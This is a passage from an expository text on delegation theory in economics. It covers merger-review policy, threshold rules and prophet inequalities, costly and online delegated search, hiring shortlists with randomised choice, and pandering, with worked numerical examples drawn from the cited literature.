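The authority should therefore accept the smallest merger whenever it does not hurt consumers, and demand a strictly larger consumer gain for each larger one. It may have to refuse the largest mergers. This is again because a merger on the threshold should be worth exactly as much as the expected fallback.

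Nocke and Whinston's 2011 version includes an example with four firms. The acquirer has a quarter of the market and a unit cost of 0.50, and the price before any merger is 0.60. Each of the three possible mergers is feasible with probability 0.75.

| Partner's market share | Partner's unit cost | Merged firm's cost at which consumers break even | Highest cost the best policy accepts | Price cut this requires |
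|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.55 | 0.450 | 0.450 | none |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.383 | 0.7% |
| 37.5% | 0.45 | 0.350 | 0.316 | 1.4% |

If consumers just break even, merging with the smallest partner raises the firms' joint profit by 0.01, and merging with the largest by 0.03. The extra price cut required of larger mergers offsets this larger gain.

How much the tougher standard gains depends on the likely cost savings. When small savings are much more common than large ones, a simple policy of accepting every merger that does not hurt consumers achieves 80 percent of the first-best gain, and the best policy achieves 90 percent. When all savings in the range are equally likely, the figures are 93.7 and 94.1 percent. The simple policy is also close to the best one when the firms are unlikely to have more than one feasible merger.

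The best policy need not be a cutoff for each partner. Suppose a small merger is always available and gives the firms and consumers 5 each with probability 0.9 and 1 each otherwise, so consumers gain 4.6 on average. The firms would always propose a large merger instead if it gave them more than 5, so the authority should refuse such a merger unless consumers gain at least 4.6. But if the large merger gives the firms a little less than 5, they will propose it only when the small merger is worth 1. The authority should then accept it even though consumers gain less than from some of the large mergers it refuses. Nocke and Whinston give a condition that rules out such gaps in the set of accepted mergers, and their four-firm example satisfies it.

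The firms' power to steer also depends on the mergers being alternatives to one another. In earlier work, Nocke and Whinston studied mergers between separate sets of firms, where one deal does not prevent another. They found conditions under which the authority should approve each merger that does not hurt consumers at the time.

### How merger guidelines compare

Competition authorities already look at the size of the merging firms. US guidelines use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares in percentage points and reaches 10,000 under monopoly. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, if market shares otherwise stay the same. In the four-firm example, the three mergers raise it by 625, 1,250 and 1,875 points. These increases are proportional to the firms' extra profits when consumers break even, so the rise in the index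 also measures how strongly the firms favour each merger.

Under the 2010 guidelines, the authorities presumed harm if a merger raised the index by more than 200 points and left it above 2,500. The guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023 lowered these thresholds to 100 and 1,800, the levels used in the 1982 guidelines. They also added a presumption against mergers that create a firm with more than 30 percent of the market and raise the index by more than 100 points. All three mergers in the example would trigger the presumption under either set of thresholds.

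The thresholds resemble Nocke and Whinston's policy but serve a different purpose. Authorities use them to identify mergers that would probably hurt consumers, and firms can respond with evidence that their merger would not. Under Nocke and Whinston's policy, the authority would refuse some large mergers even when it knows that consumers would benefit. So the thresholds do not show that authorities correct for the deals that firms choose not to propose.

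For the narrower task of spotting harmful mergers, Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, argue that authorities should look at the rise in the index and ignore its level. Using estimates of demand for leading beer brands, they simulated mergers in local markets and calculated the cost savings needed to protect consumers. If a typical merger cut costs by 3 percent, consumers began to lose once the index rose by between 150 and 200 points. The 2010 thresholds benefited consumers on balance only if savings reached 5 percent. They consider savings that large unlikely in a typical merger, but note that evidence on actual savings is very limited.

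Enforcement has been looser than the thresholds suggest. Among mergers that the Federal Trade Commission investigated in depth between 1996 and 2011, many that met the presumption of harm went through without conditions.

### Can an authority keep refusing good deals?

A consumer standard leads the firms to propose B only if they expect the authority to keep rejecting A. In *Internal versus External Growth in Industries with Scale Economies*, Mermelstein, Nocke and colleagues (2020) use a computer model where firms grow by investing as well as by merging, and compare authorities that can commit to a merger policy with those that cannot. They find that the ability to commit can raise welfare significantly.

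Repeated dealings may make it harder for the authority to keep restricting what firms can propose. In *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (Li 2023), the principal announces a permission set each period but cannot commit to future sets. The agent either picks a permitted candidate or stays silent. Suppose the authority begins by permitting only B. If the firms stay silent, it suspects that B does not exist and is tempted to permit A. Firms that have both will wait for this. Li proves that if the agent is patient enough, the only equilibrium outcome is that the principal permits everything immediately. In the two-merger example, patient enough means that the firms would rather have 10 next period than 4 now.

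Mallick and Teoman (2023), in *The Art of Waiting*, reach the opposite result by changing who makes the offers. In their model, the agent (here, the firms) proposes one candidate at a time, and the principal (the authority) can only accept or reject it. Firms that have B propose it at once. Firms that have only A wait until delay has reduced its value to them from 10 to 4, and the authority then accepts it. If firms propose A too early, the authority concludes that they are hiding B and keeps rejecting A. Firms with both mergers therefore gain nothing by holding out for A.

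If the authority could commit to accepting A with probability 0.4, the firms would value that lottery at 4 and be willing to propose B instead. The authority would get 10 when B exists and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 when it does not. At p = 0.8, its average payoff would be 8.64, compared with 8 under either of the original rules. Delay gives almost the same payoffs as the lottery when the firms can make proposals frequently and both sides discount the future equally.

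Mallick and Teoman suggest that antitrust authorities might benefit from letting agents propose projects, and in real merger review firms do propose the deals. But they prove only that such an equilibrium exists, and with more than two possible projects they need further conditions. The wait may also be impractically long. If firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, a gain of 10 takes nearly ten years to fall in value to 4.

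A legislature can commit more simply by giving the authority a goal different from its own. An authority that must protect consumers has no reason to accept A, even when the firms propose nothing else and the legislators prefer A to nothing. The firms then gain nothing by waiting for the authority to relent, unless they can persuade the legislature to change the law.

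## Hidden searches: what an acceptance threshold guarantees

Armstrong and Vickers looked for the best rule when the authority knows a good deal about the mergers on offer. Kleinberg and Kleinberg looked instead for a rule that protects the principal even if the agent's interests are completely opposed. They showed that even then, when the agent draws n candidates independently and proposes one, a suitable threshold on x secures at least half of the first best on average.

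They also proved that no deterministic procedure, however elaborate, can beat accepting or refusing a single proposal. In their model the principal checks only the candidate it adopts, so an agent asked for a full list could pad it with made-up candidates. Demanding all three candidates, as in the opening example, works only if the principal can check each one.

### Ten draws

Suppose the agent draws ten candidates, and each is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to the principal. The best of the ten is worth 10/11 on average, or about 0.91. A fully hostile agent always prefers the candidate that is worse for the principal, but would rather have any candidate accepted than none. If the principal has no rule, this agent proposes the worst of the ten, which is worth about 0.09 on average.

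With a threshold of t, the hostile agent proposes the worst candidate above t. All ten fall below t with probability t¹⁰, and then the principal gets nothing. Its average payoff is

t − t¹⁰ + (1 − t¹¹)/11.

This is highest at a threshold of about 0.77, where the principal gets 0.78, or 86 percent of the first best.

Most agents want something different from what the principal wants, but are not hostile. If y is independent of x, the agent's choice among the acceptable candidates is effectively random for the principal. The principal then gets (1 − t¹⁰)(1 + t)/2 on average, which is about 0.83 at a threshold of t = 0.72.

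| Threshold | Chance that nothing passes | Payoff, hostile agent | Payoff, agent with unrelated tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 0.64 | 1% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 0.72 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.77 | 7% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 0.93 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

If the principal mistakes one of the two agents for the other and so uses the wrong threshold, it loses only about 0.01. When the threshold is very high, the agent's tastes hardly matter, because there is rarely more than one acceptable candidate.

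### The gambler and the prophet

The general result comes from a problem in probability theory. A gambler is offered n prizes one at a time. He knows the distribution of each prize but sees its value only when it arrives, and he must then either take it and stop or give it up for good. A prophet who could foresee all the values would take the largest. In the 1970s, Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston showed that if the prizes are independent, the gambler can get at least half as much as the prophet on average. Results of this kind are called prophet inequalities. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that the gambler can achieve the same guarantee by setting one fixed threshold and taking the first prize that exceeds it.

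If the gambler sees the agent's candidates in the agent's order of preference, favourite first, he takes the first one above the threshold. In delegation, the agent faces the same threshold and proposes its favourite among the candidates above it, which is the same candidate.

The match needs care because the agent's order can depend on the values. A hostile agent, for instance, puts the worst candidates first, so the gambler's guarantee must hold even against an adversary who sees every prize before choosing the order. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020) point out in *Delegated Stochastic Probing* that the guarantee of Samuel-Cahn's threshold does hold in this case.

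### Why the principal keeps half

Let θ be a threshold that the best candidate exceeds with probability 1/2. A candidate's excess is the amount by which it exceeds θ, or zero if it falls short. Let S be the sum of the n candidates' average excesses.

The best candidate is never worth more than θ plus the sum of the excesses, so the first best is at most θ + S.

Under the threshold rule, some candidate passes half the time, and the principal then gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to its average payoff. The principal also gets the proposed candidate's excess over θ, which we count only when a single candidate passes. For any given candidate, the chance that all the others fail is at least the chance that every candidate fails, which is 1/2. Since the candidates are independent, the chance that the others fail does not depend on how good the given candidate is. So the principal gets at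 least half of each candidate's average excess, or at least S/2 in total. Its average payoff is therefore at least (θ + S)/2, which is at least half the first best.

The proof does not depend on the agent's preferences. If only one candidate passes, the agent has no alternative to propose. The agent can steer the choice when several pass, but the proof counts the principal's payoff as only θ, the least a passing candidate can give. The principal therefore needs no information about y, and the correlation between x and y does not matter.

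The guarantee does, however, require that the agent gain something from every acceptable candidate, because otherwise it may as well propose nothing, whatever the threshold. When some individual values have positive probability, there may be no threshold that is met with probability exactly 1/2. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that the principal can still get the guarantee by choosing a suitable θ and the right rule, accept or refuse, for candidates worth exactly θ.

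In the ten-draw example, the threshold in this proof is 0.93. The principal gets 0.48 on average from a hostile agent, only slightly more than the guaranteed 0.45, and gets nothing half the time. A different threshold often gives a better guarantee. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) sets θ equal to S. If some candidate passes with probability p, the same argument gives the principal at least pθ + (1 − p)S, which now equals θ, while the first best is at most 2θ. With ten uniform draws, S is 5(1 − θ)², so the threshold is 0.64. The principal then gets at least 0.64 on average from any agent, or 71 percent of the first best.

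### Why it cannot always keep more

Bechtel and Dughmi define the delegation gap as the fraction of the first best that the principal can secure. The name is a little confusing, since a larger gap is better and a gap of 1 means that the principal loses nothing by delegating. When the principal chooses a single candidate, the gap is exactly one half in the worst case.

Two candidates are enough to show this. One is worth 1 for certain. The other is worth 100 with probability 1/100 and nothing otherwise. The agent gets almost nothing from the risky candidate. If the principal accepts the safe candidate, the agent always proposes it and the principal gets 1. If the principal refuses it, the principal gets 100 with probability 1/100, which is again 1 on average. The first best is 1.99. Seeing the agent's payoffs would not help the principal, who would still have to decide whether to accept the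 safe candidate without knowing what the risky one was worth.

Accepting some candidates at random can help the principal. Suppose the agent gets 1 from the safe candidate and 0.5 from the risky one, and the principal accepts the safe one with a probability just under one half. The agent then proposes the risky candidate whenever it is worth 100 to the principal, who gets about 1.5 on average. But the less the agent gets from the risky candidate, the less often the principal can accept the safe one and still have the agent propose the risky one. Bechtel and Dughmi prove that, in the worst case, random rules do no better than one half either.

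### Stronger guarantees

The principal can secure a larger share of the first best if the agent's tastes are unrelated to its own. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a threshold secures at least 1 − 1/e of the first best, or about 63 percent, when all candidates come from the same continuous distribution and x and y are independent.

To see why, let q be the chance that a single candidate passes, and A its average excess. The first best is at most θ + nA, as before. A candidate that passes is worth θ + A/q on average, and so is the agent's proposal, because the agent in effect picks at random from those that pass. If θ is set so that the probability that nothing passes is 1/e, then (1 − q)ⁿ = 1/e, which makes q smaller than 1/n and A/q larger than nA. The agent therefore has a proposal 63 percent of the time, and it is worth more on average than θ + nA.

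If the principal can also observe y, it can demand a higher x from candidates the agent likes more, as in merger review. The guarantee then approaches 74.5 percent as the number of candidates grows. This rule works like the strategy of a gambler who is choosy early on and becomes less so as the prizes run out, with higher-y candidates treated as earlier arrivals. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove a bound of 0.745 × (1 − 6/n) for n candidates, which exceeds 63 percent only when n is at least 40.

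Each of these figures is the best possible under its conditions. The worst cases are distributions where much of the value lies in rare, very good candidates, which is why the principal does so much better with ten uniform draws. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how many candidates the agent examined matters more to the principal than knowing what the agent gains.

### Paying to check each option

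In the results so far, the agent searches for free. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also consider costly search over a known list of options, such as the standard ways of structuring a merger. Both sides know what each option would be worth, but not which options are feasible. Option i is feasible with probability pᵢ, and the agent must pay cᵢ to find out whether it is. These costs reduce the principal's payoff as well as the agent's.

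A principal searching without an agent would follow a rule that Martin Weitzman published in 1979. The principal gives each option a priority of xᵢ − cᵢ/pᵢ, checks the options in descending order, and takes the first feasible one. For example, an option worth 10 that costs 1 to check and is feasible half the time has a priority of 8. An option worth 12 that costs the same to check but is feasible only one time in five has a priority of 7, so the principal checks it second.

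The agent checks options in the order it prefers, ranked by yᵢ − cᵢ/pᵢ. The principal can still secure half of what its own search would yield, net of costs, if it sets a threshold on its priorities instead of on x. If the agent can check only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32 percent.

This works because each option has only two outcomes. The principal knows in advance that it will accept an option if the option is feasible, so the agent can count on the reward. Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022), in *Delegated Pandora's Box*, show that with more outcomes the guarantee can fall to roughly 1/n.

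Their example has ten options, each costing 0.95 to check. An option is worth 10 to the principal with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing. Independently, it is worth a very large amount M to the agent with probability 1/M and otherwise nothing. On average, a check brings each side 1, barely more than it costs. A principal searching alone would check options until it found a 10, and would make 0.33 on average.

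If the principal delegates and refuses options that are worthless to it, the agent's average reward from a check falls from 1 to 0.1. The principal must therefore accept some bad proposals to get any search, as in merger review with costly search. But if it does, the agent keeps looking for its own prize after finding a 10, and the principal bears the cost of every check. The principal's best policy is to let the agent check just one option, which earns the principal about 0.05. With a hundred options and a correspondingly thinner margin, the principal would keep less than 2 percent of what it could earn by searching alone.

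Bechtel and colleagues show that the principal can again secure a constant fraction of the first best if it can decide how to split the cost of each check. In the example, it could charge the agent the full 0.95, accept anything, and make more than 6 on average, because the agent would be paying for a search that also turns up 10s. This assumes that an agent that has found nothing for itself will still propose a 10. Having the principal pay for everything is not enough on its own, since an agent that searches for free has no reason to stop, but it does work if delegation also makes checks cheaper, for instance because the agent is a specialist. When the principal wants a single option and the agent's checks cost half as much, the principal can secure half of what it would have made at the original cost.

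### Candidates that expire

A recruiter or a financial consultant often cannot collect all the candidates before choosing, because good ones disappear. *Delegated Online Search*, by Braun, Hahn and colleagues, models an agent who sees one candidate per round and must propose it at once or lose it. The first proposal ends the search, whether or not the principal accepts it.

They give an example with two rounds, shown here with the principal's value first.

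| Round | Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | 0.75 |
| 1 | (8, 3) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 0.75 |
| 2 | (4, 16) | 0.25 |

If the principal searched for itself, it would take the 8 if it appeared and otherwise wait for the 4, for an average of 5. If it delegates and is willing to accept (4, 16), the agent can wait for a 0.25 chance of getting 16, which is worth 4 on average. The agent will therefore pass up the 3 it could have in the first round, even though that candidate would give the principal 8. The principal then gets at most 4. It would average 4.25 by accepting only (8, 3) and (4, 2), although this means refusing (4, 16), which is also worth 4 to it. If it could not see the agent's payoffs, it could not tell the two second-round candidates apart and would again get at most 4.

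This temptation to wait becomes severe when there are many rounds and the agent's payoffs vary widely. Braun and colleagues prove that the principal may then be unable to keep more than a fraction of order 1/n. It can always get 1/n by accepting candidates only from the round with the highest average value. Their worst cases are extreme, since the agent's best payoff is larger than its worst by a factor that grows like a power of nⁿ. When the agent's payoffs vary less and the principal can see them, the guarantee declines slowly as the payoffs spread out and does not depend on the number of rounds.

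The gambler in the prophet problem also sees one prize at a time, yet he secures at least half the expected value of the best prize because he has a single goal and sticks to his threshold. In ordinary delegation, the agent sees every option before choosing, and its preferences take the place of the order of arrival. Here the options also arrive in a real order, and the agent decides when to stop based on what it hopes to get in later rounds.

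### When the principal cannot check values

All of these thresholds require the principal to verify x for the proposed candidate. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies a principal that can't verify x and can only allow or forbid options by name. The agent's payoff from option i is the principal's value plus a bias bᵢ that both sides know. For example, when a firm lets a specialist choose equipment, the specialist cares about quality but not price, so the price is the bias.

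In this setting the principal may lose almost everything. In one example, there are ten options, each worth just under 1 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, and their biases are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Any difference in bias exceeds any difference in value, so the agent picks the permitted option with the highest bias, regardless of its value. The principal gets about 0.1 from any menu, while the first best is about 0.65. With n options, the principal gets about 1/n.

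Khodabakhsh and colleagues therefore compare simple menus with the best menu instead of the first best. If the values are independent, a cap on the bias, such as a budget for the equipment or a price limit on a doctor's treatments, gives the principal at least a third of what the best menu would. That guarantee fails if the agent also has an outside option of uncertain value that the principal cannot forbid. Finding the best menu exactly is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for large problems. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) improves on the cap with a method that gets as close to the best menu as the principal likes in a reasonable computing time. The best menu can still be far below the first best.

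### Choosing several candidates at once

The principal often wants a set of candidates, such as a team or a portfolio, and the agent proposes the whole set. A threshold for each item may not be enough. In an example from Abdi and colleagues, the principal can take any two of three items. Two are safe, and each is worth 1 to the principal and 2 to the agent. The third is worth 12 to the principal with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, and is worth 1 to the agent. If any pair is acceptable, the agent proposes the two safe items and the principal gets 2. If the principal allows at most one safe item, the agent adds the risky one whenever it is good enough to pass. The principal then gets 4 on average, compared with a first best of 4.75.

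Reserving places in this way works whenever the permitted sets form a matroid, a family in which you can always add some item from a larger set to a smaller one and get another permitted set. "Any five people" is a matroid, and so is "at most two from each department". Bechtel and Dughmi's approach secured a quarter of the first best for matroids. In November 2026, Abdi and colleagues raised this to one half, the same as for a single choice, with a proof they developed with OpenAI's Astra model and checked in the proof assistant Lean.

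A budget is usually not a matroid, because one expensive item can block several cheap ones. It belongs to a wider class, called downward-closed, in which a permissible set stays permissible when items are dropped. No gambler can guarantee a constant fraction of the prophet's winnings across this whole class. But in 2025, Kiarash Banihashem, MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi, Piotr Krysta and Suho Shin found a delegation rule that secures about 11 percent of the first best. They also proved that the exact correspondence with prophet inequalities holds only for matroids. *Algorithmic Delegation* (Shin, 2026) describes their rule as a combination of thresholds for single items and thresholds for whole sets.

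Delegation is easier here because the agent sees every item before it proposes anything. A gambler who must collect a total of at least 100 may take an early item that blocks the set he needed. An informed agent can find such a set whenever one exists, and will do so if nothing less is acceptable. In *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*, Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) show that a single threshold on the total value secures 30 percent of the first best, and that a more complicated rule secures just over 41 percent. They also prove that no rule can guarantee more than about 48 percent, so the best possible guarantee is slightly worse than with a matroid.

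### Learning the distribution

To set a threshold, the principal has to know roughly what good candidates are worth. Suppose it chooses 0.77 in the ten-draw example because it believes that values run from 0 to 1. If they actually run from 0 to 0.7, no candidate passes, and if they run from 0 to 10, almost all do and a hostile agent delivers 1.7 when the first best is 9.1. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that with a single agent, no rule chosen without knowing the distribution can guarantee any fixed fraction of the first best. The same problem can arise when the principal knows the distribution but the candidates are not independent. If a boom or a slump moves all the values together, the principal does not know which scale applies, and the guarantee of one half no longer holds.

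A few past samples can be enough, though. Suppose the principal knows nothing about the distribution but has seen ten earlier draws from it and uses the best one as its threshold. With uniform draws and a hostile agent, it gets 0.46 on average, which is half the first best. For the gambler's problem with matroids, a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2026 shows that one past sample of each prize guarantees a constant fraction, even if the adversary knows both the samples and the values.

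A principal that delegates repeatedly can also learn as it goes. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice*, by Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, studies a principal that announces a new permission set each round and uses the agent's responses to estimate what is available. The aim is to make the principal's total shortfall, measured against the best permission set it could have used, grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall tends to zero. Because the benchmark is the best permission set and not the first best, even a principal that has learned everything still bears the usual loss from delegating.

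Learning is straightforward when the agent cares only about the current round, because it always proposes its favourite acceptable candidate. An agent that looks ahead may hold back good candidates early on so that the principal thinks they are rare and relaxes its rule. The algorithms of Hajiaghayi and colleagues can also handle this, provided similar candidates have similar payoffs. Competition among several agents can also make up for missing knowledge, but a principal with only one agent has to consider that its evidence about what is available may come from the party that gains from a low threshold.

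## Hiring shortlists: random choice among several proposals

A university with many departments may know too little about each job market to set a threshold. It could instead ask a department for a list of candidates and pick one at random, which would at least give everyone on the list an equal chance.

If the university draws uniformly from the shortlist, the department still controls who is hired. The department's expected payoff is the average of y over the names it lists, and adding anyone below its favourite lowers that average, so it lists only its favourite. If the university requires k names, the department lists its top k. In the opening example, with candidates worth (9, 1), (6, 5) and (2, 8), the university gets 2 from a list of one and an average of 4 from a required list of two. If the department's tastes are unrelated to the university's, a longer list doesn't help, because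 the department's top k are no better for the university than any other k.

The university does somewhat better by picking its own favourite from a compulsory list of k candidates. To get a particular candidate hired, the department must then fill the list with k − 1 others whom the university likes less. The department can still get any candidate hired except the university's k − 1 least-liked. The rule also requires the university to know that the department has k candidates to list.

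### Balancing two regrets

Suppose there are two possible candidates, N and S. N is worth 4 to the university and 8 to the department. S is worth 10 to the university and 2 to the department. The university can check the value of anyone the department proposes, but it has no idea how likely each candidate is to exist. It wants to keep its largest possible regret small.

| University's rule when the department proposes N alone | University gets if only N exists | University gets if both exist | Largest regret |
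|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Accept with probability 1/4 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Accept with probability 1/2, and allow a list | 2 | 8 | 2 |

As with the lottery in the merger example, accepting N a quarter of the time gives the department no more than it gets from S, so the department is willing to propose S when it has both.

If the department can propose a list, the university can accept N more often when N is proposed alone. Suppose it does so half the time. The department can then expect a payoff of 4 by hiding S. To match this, the university promises to hire N with probability 1/3 and S with probability 2/3 if the department lists both. Listing both gives the department an expected payoff of 8/3 + 4/3 = 4 and the university 4/3 + 20/3 = 8, compared with the university's 2 when N is proposed alone. The university gains because when it doesn't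 hire N, it now hires S instead of leaving the post empty.

If the university accepts a lone N with probability p, its regret is 4 − 4p when only N exists and 8p − 2 when both N and S exist. These are equal at p = 1/2, which is a hedge for a university that cannot estimate the chance that S exists. If N always existed, a university that knew this chance would always accept a lone N when the chance was below one third, and accept it a quarter of the time when the chance was higher.

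### The general rules

Guo and Shmaya solve this problem when any finite set of candidates may exist. They scale payoffs so that no candidate is worth more than 1 to either side. Let y₀ be the least a candidate can be worth to the department, and suppose a candidate can be worth as little as 0 to the university.

First, suppose the department may propose only one name, and that it has a candidate worth x to the university and 1 to itself. If the university accepts this candidate with a probability above y₀, the department will hide a star worth 1 to the university and y₀ to itself, and the university's regret is at least 1 − x. If the university accepts with probability y₀ or less, and no one else is available, its regret is at least (1 − y₀)x. The two bounds are equal at x = 1/(2 − y₀), so no rule can guarantee a regret below

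R = (1 − y₀)/(2 − y₀).

The university can achieve this by always accepting a candidate worth at least 1 − R to it and accepting any other with probability y₀/y, which falls as the department's gain from the candidate, y, rises. Every weak candidate then gives the department the same expected payoff, y₀. The department proposes a strong candidate if it has one. If it has only weak ones, it is willing to propose whichever gives the university the highest expected payoff. When y₀ is 0, the university rejects all weak candidates, and the rule becomes an ordinary threshold of one half.

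Now let the department propose a list, with y₀ = 0. Suppose the university hires a candidate worth x with probability p when that candidate is the only one proposed. If the department has no other candidate, the university's regret is (1 − p)x. If the department also has a candidate worth 1 to the university and nothing to itself, only hiring the weaker candidate can give the department the payoff it would get by proposing that candidate alone. The university must therefore still hire the weaker candidate with probability p, and its regret is p(1 − x). The two regrets are equal when p = x, and each is then x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4.

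In the general rule, the university works out what each listed name would have earned the department if proposed alone, and promises the department the largest of these amounts. It then chooses the lottery that is best for itself among those that deliver exactly this promise. For positive y₀ the worst-case regret is

R = (1 − y₀)(2 − y₀ − 2√(1 − y₀))/y₀².

The university again accepts a lone candidate for sure if x is at least 1 − R. Otherwise it accepts the candidate with probability q + (1 − q)y₀/y, where q = R/(1 − x).

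| Least a candidate gives the department, y₀ | Worst regret, one name | Sure acceptance from | Worst regret, list allowed | Sure acceptance of a lone name from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With payoffs out of 10 and a minimum of 2 for the department, the rule accepts a lone N 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent that was best when N and S were the only possibilities. If the department lists both, the university gets 7.8 on average.

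When y₀ is 0, the university needs both the list and the lottery to bring its worst regret below 1/2. With a list but no lottery, the only way to make the department reveal a star it does not care about is to refuse its preferred candidate whenever it proposes that candidate alone, and the worst regret stays at 1/2. The worst regret is also 1/2 with a lottery but no list. Using the two together lowers it to 1/4.

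The gain is much smaller when the university knows that every candidate is good. If every candidate is worth at least 0.9 to it, and y₀ is 0, allowing a list cuts the worst regret only from 0.10 to 0.09. Guo and Shmaya suggest that this sort of comparison may explain why search committees often name several finalists for a deanship. The post matters enough to justify the extra work of reviewing more people.

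The rules further require that the university can observe y, the department's gain, which is harder to check than a candidate's record. They also assume that the university prepares for the worst set of candidates but averages over its own lottery. A university that prepared for the worst draw as well would gain nothing by randomising.

The department is also indifferent between listing everyone and proposing only its best candidate. The university can break the tie by accepting slightly more often when the list is longer, with almost no increase in regret, provided the department gains something from at least one candidate.

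### Why two names are enough

The university can get the same guarantee from a list of two. The department names the candidate who would earn the department the most if proposed alone, and the university's favourite. The first fixes the promise, and the second is the fallback. The university then does as well as if these two were the only candidates, so its regret is within the general limit. Leaving out the other candidates does not change the benchmark, because the university's overall favourite is on the list.

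A third name can still help. Suppose y₀ is 0 and three candidates, scored out of 10, are worth (8, 1), (6.8, 5) and (5, 8), with the value to the university first and the value to the department second. Proposed alone, the third candidate would give the department the highest expected value, 4. If the department lists only the first and third, the university can give it that 4 by choosing between them at random, and gets 6.7 itself. If the department lists all three, the university can give it the same 4 by hiring the first a quarter of the time and the second otherwise, and gets 7.1. Three names are always enough, because the best lottery requires at most two candidates and the value promised to the department depends on one.

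Armstrong and Vickers had already shown by example that a principal who knows the distribution can gain from lotteries or from letting the agent propose several projects. *Screening for Choice Sets*, a 2026 paper, notes that they kept their model tractable by having the agent propose one project, which the principal accepts or rejects. Minimising worst-case regret makes the problem solvable with lotteries and several projects, but it ignores how likely the worst case is.

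Shortlists can also be optimal when applicants report their own value. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2014) find that, without payments, the best hiring rule is a shortlisting procedure if there are many applicants. With fewer, it is a restricted auction in which applicants bid the value they would bring.

### Recommending whoever will get through

A university can read a candidate's CV, but it may have to take the department's word for how the candidate will develop. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an agent whose claims the principal cannot check. The agent ranks the candidates the same way the principal does, but gives no weight to what the principal could do with the money if it hired no one.

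In their example, candidate 1 is worth 1 or 7 and candidate 2 is worth 4 or 6, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose the university values the money it saves by leaving the post empty at 5.2. If the department always recommended the better candidate, it would recommend candidate 1 only when candidate 1 was worth 7. It would recommend candidate 2 whenever candidate 1 was worth 1, so a recommended candidate 2 would be worth 5 on average, and the university would refuse. Candidate 1 therefore looks better when recommended, even though candidate 2 has the higher average value overall (5 rather than 4).

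In equilibrium, the university always accepts candidate 1 and accepts candidate 2 a quarter of the time. When the values are 1 and 4, the department expects 1 from recommending either candidate, and it recommends candidate 1 a third of the time. Che and colleagues call this pandering. Pandering makes a recommendation of candidate 2 more credible, because the department recommends candidate 2 less often when that candidate is worth only 4. The average value of candidate 2 when recommended rises to exactly 5.2, so the university is willing to accept some of the time.

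The university gets 5.75 on average in this equilibrium. It would get 6 by letting the department decide, since the department would always hire the better candidate. It would get about 6.08 by committing to the same acceptance probabilities, 1 and 1/4. The department would still be indifferent when the values are 1 and 4, but it could now recommend candidate 2 every time without the university changing its rule.

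With continuous values, Che and colleagues find that even the best rule the university can commit to leaves some pandering, though less than without commitment. The university can implement such a rule by giving the decision to a dean who counts part of the cost of the post. They also show that full delegation beats communication alone whenever pandering occurs, which is a reason to give departments unconditional hiring budgets. Such budgets are less attractive if the department and the university also disagree about the candidates.

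### Lotteries over actions on a scale

Lotteries are less useful in Holmström's model, where the agent picks an action from a scale and wants it to exceed the state s by a bias b. The principal could add a random spread to each action, with a larger spread for higher actions. If an action has mean m and variance σ², the principal loses (m − s)² + σ² and the agent loses (m − s − b)² + σ². A menu with σ² = 2bm removes the bias because the agent then always picks m = s.

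The spread also hurts the principal. With equally likely states, the variance averages b, so at b = 0.25 the principal loses 0.25, four times what it would lose by giving the agent full freedom. A principal that minded the spread much less than the agent did could gain from such a menu.

Kovac and Mylovanov (2006), in *Stochastic Mechanisms in Settings without Monetary Transfers*, give an example in which lotteries bring the principal arbitrarily close to its first best. But they also prove that the best rule uses no lottery under squared losses and a regularity condition on the distribution and the bias.

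The principal may again randomize when the distribution is unknown to them. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal draws a permission set at random and the agent chooses an action from that set. The best rule has to permit some high actions without permitting those just below them, so drawing only unbroken ranges of actions is not optimal.

### Why a department may volunteer a list

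A department may offer several names even when no rule rewards it, because it does not know whom the university would refuse. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) analyses this case, with search committees among its examples. The proposer wants the outcome to be 1, while the other side prefers a point, v, that only it knows. The proposer offers a menu of outcomes, and the other side chooses the one closest to v, or refuses them all if 0, the outcome of refusal, is closer.

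Suppose v lies between 0 and 1 and the proposer's payoff equals the outcome. If low values of v are more likely, with density 2(1 − v), offering only 1 succeeds a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 0.25. The best single offer, 2/3, yields 0.30 on average. Offering everything from 0 to 1 yields 0.33, even though the other side then always gets its favourite. If high values are more likely, with density 2v, offering everything yields 0.67, less than the 0.75 from offering only 1.

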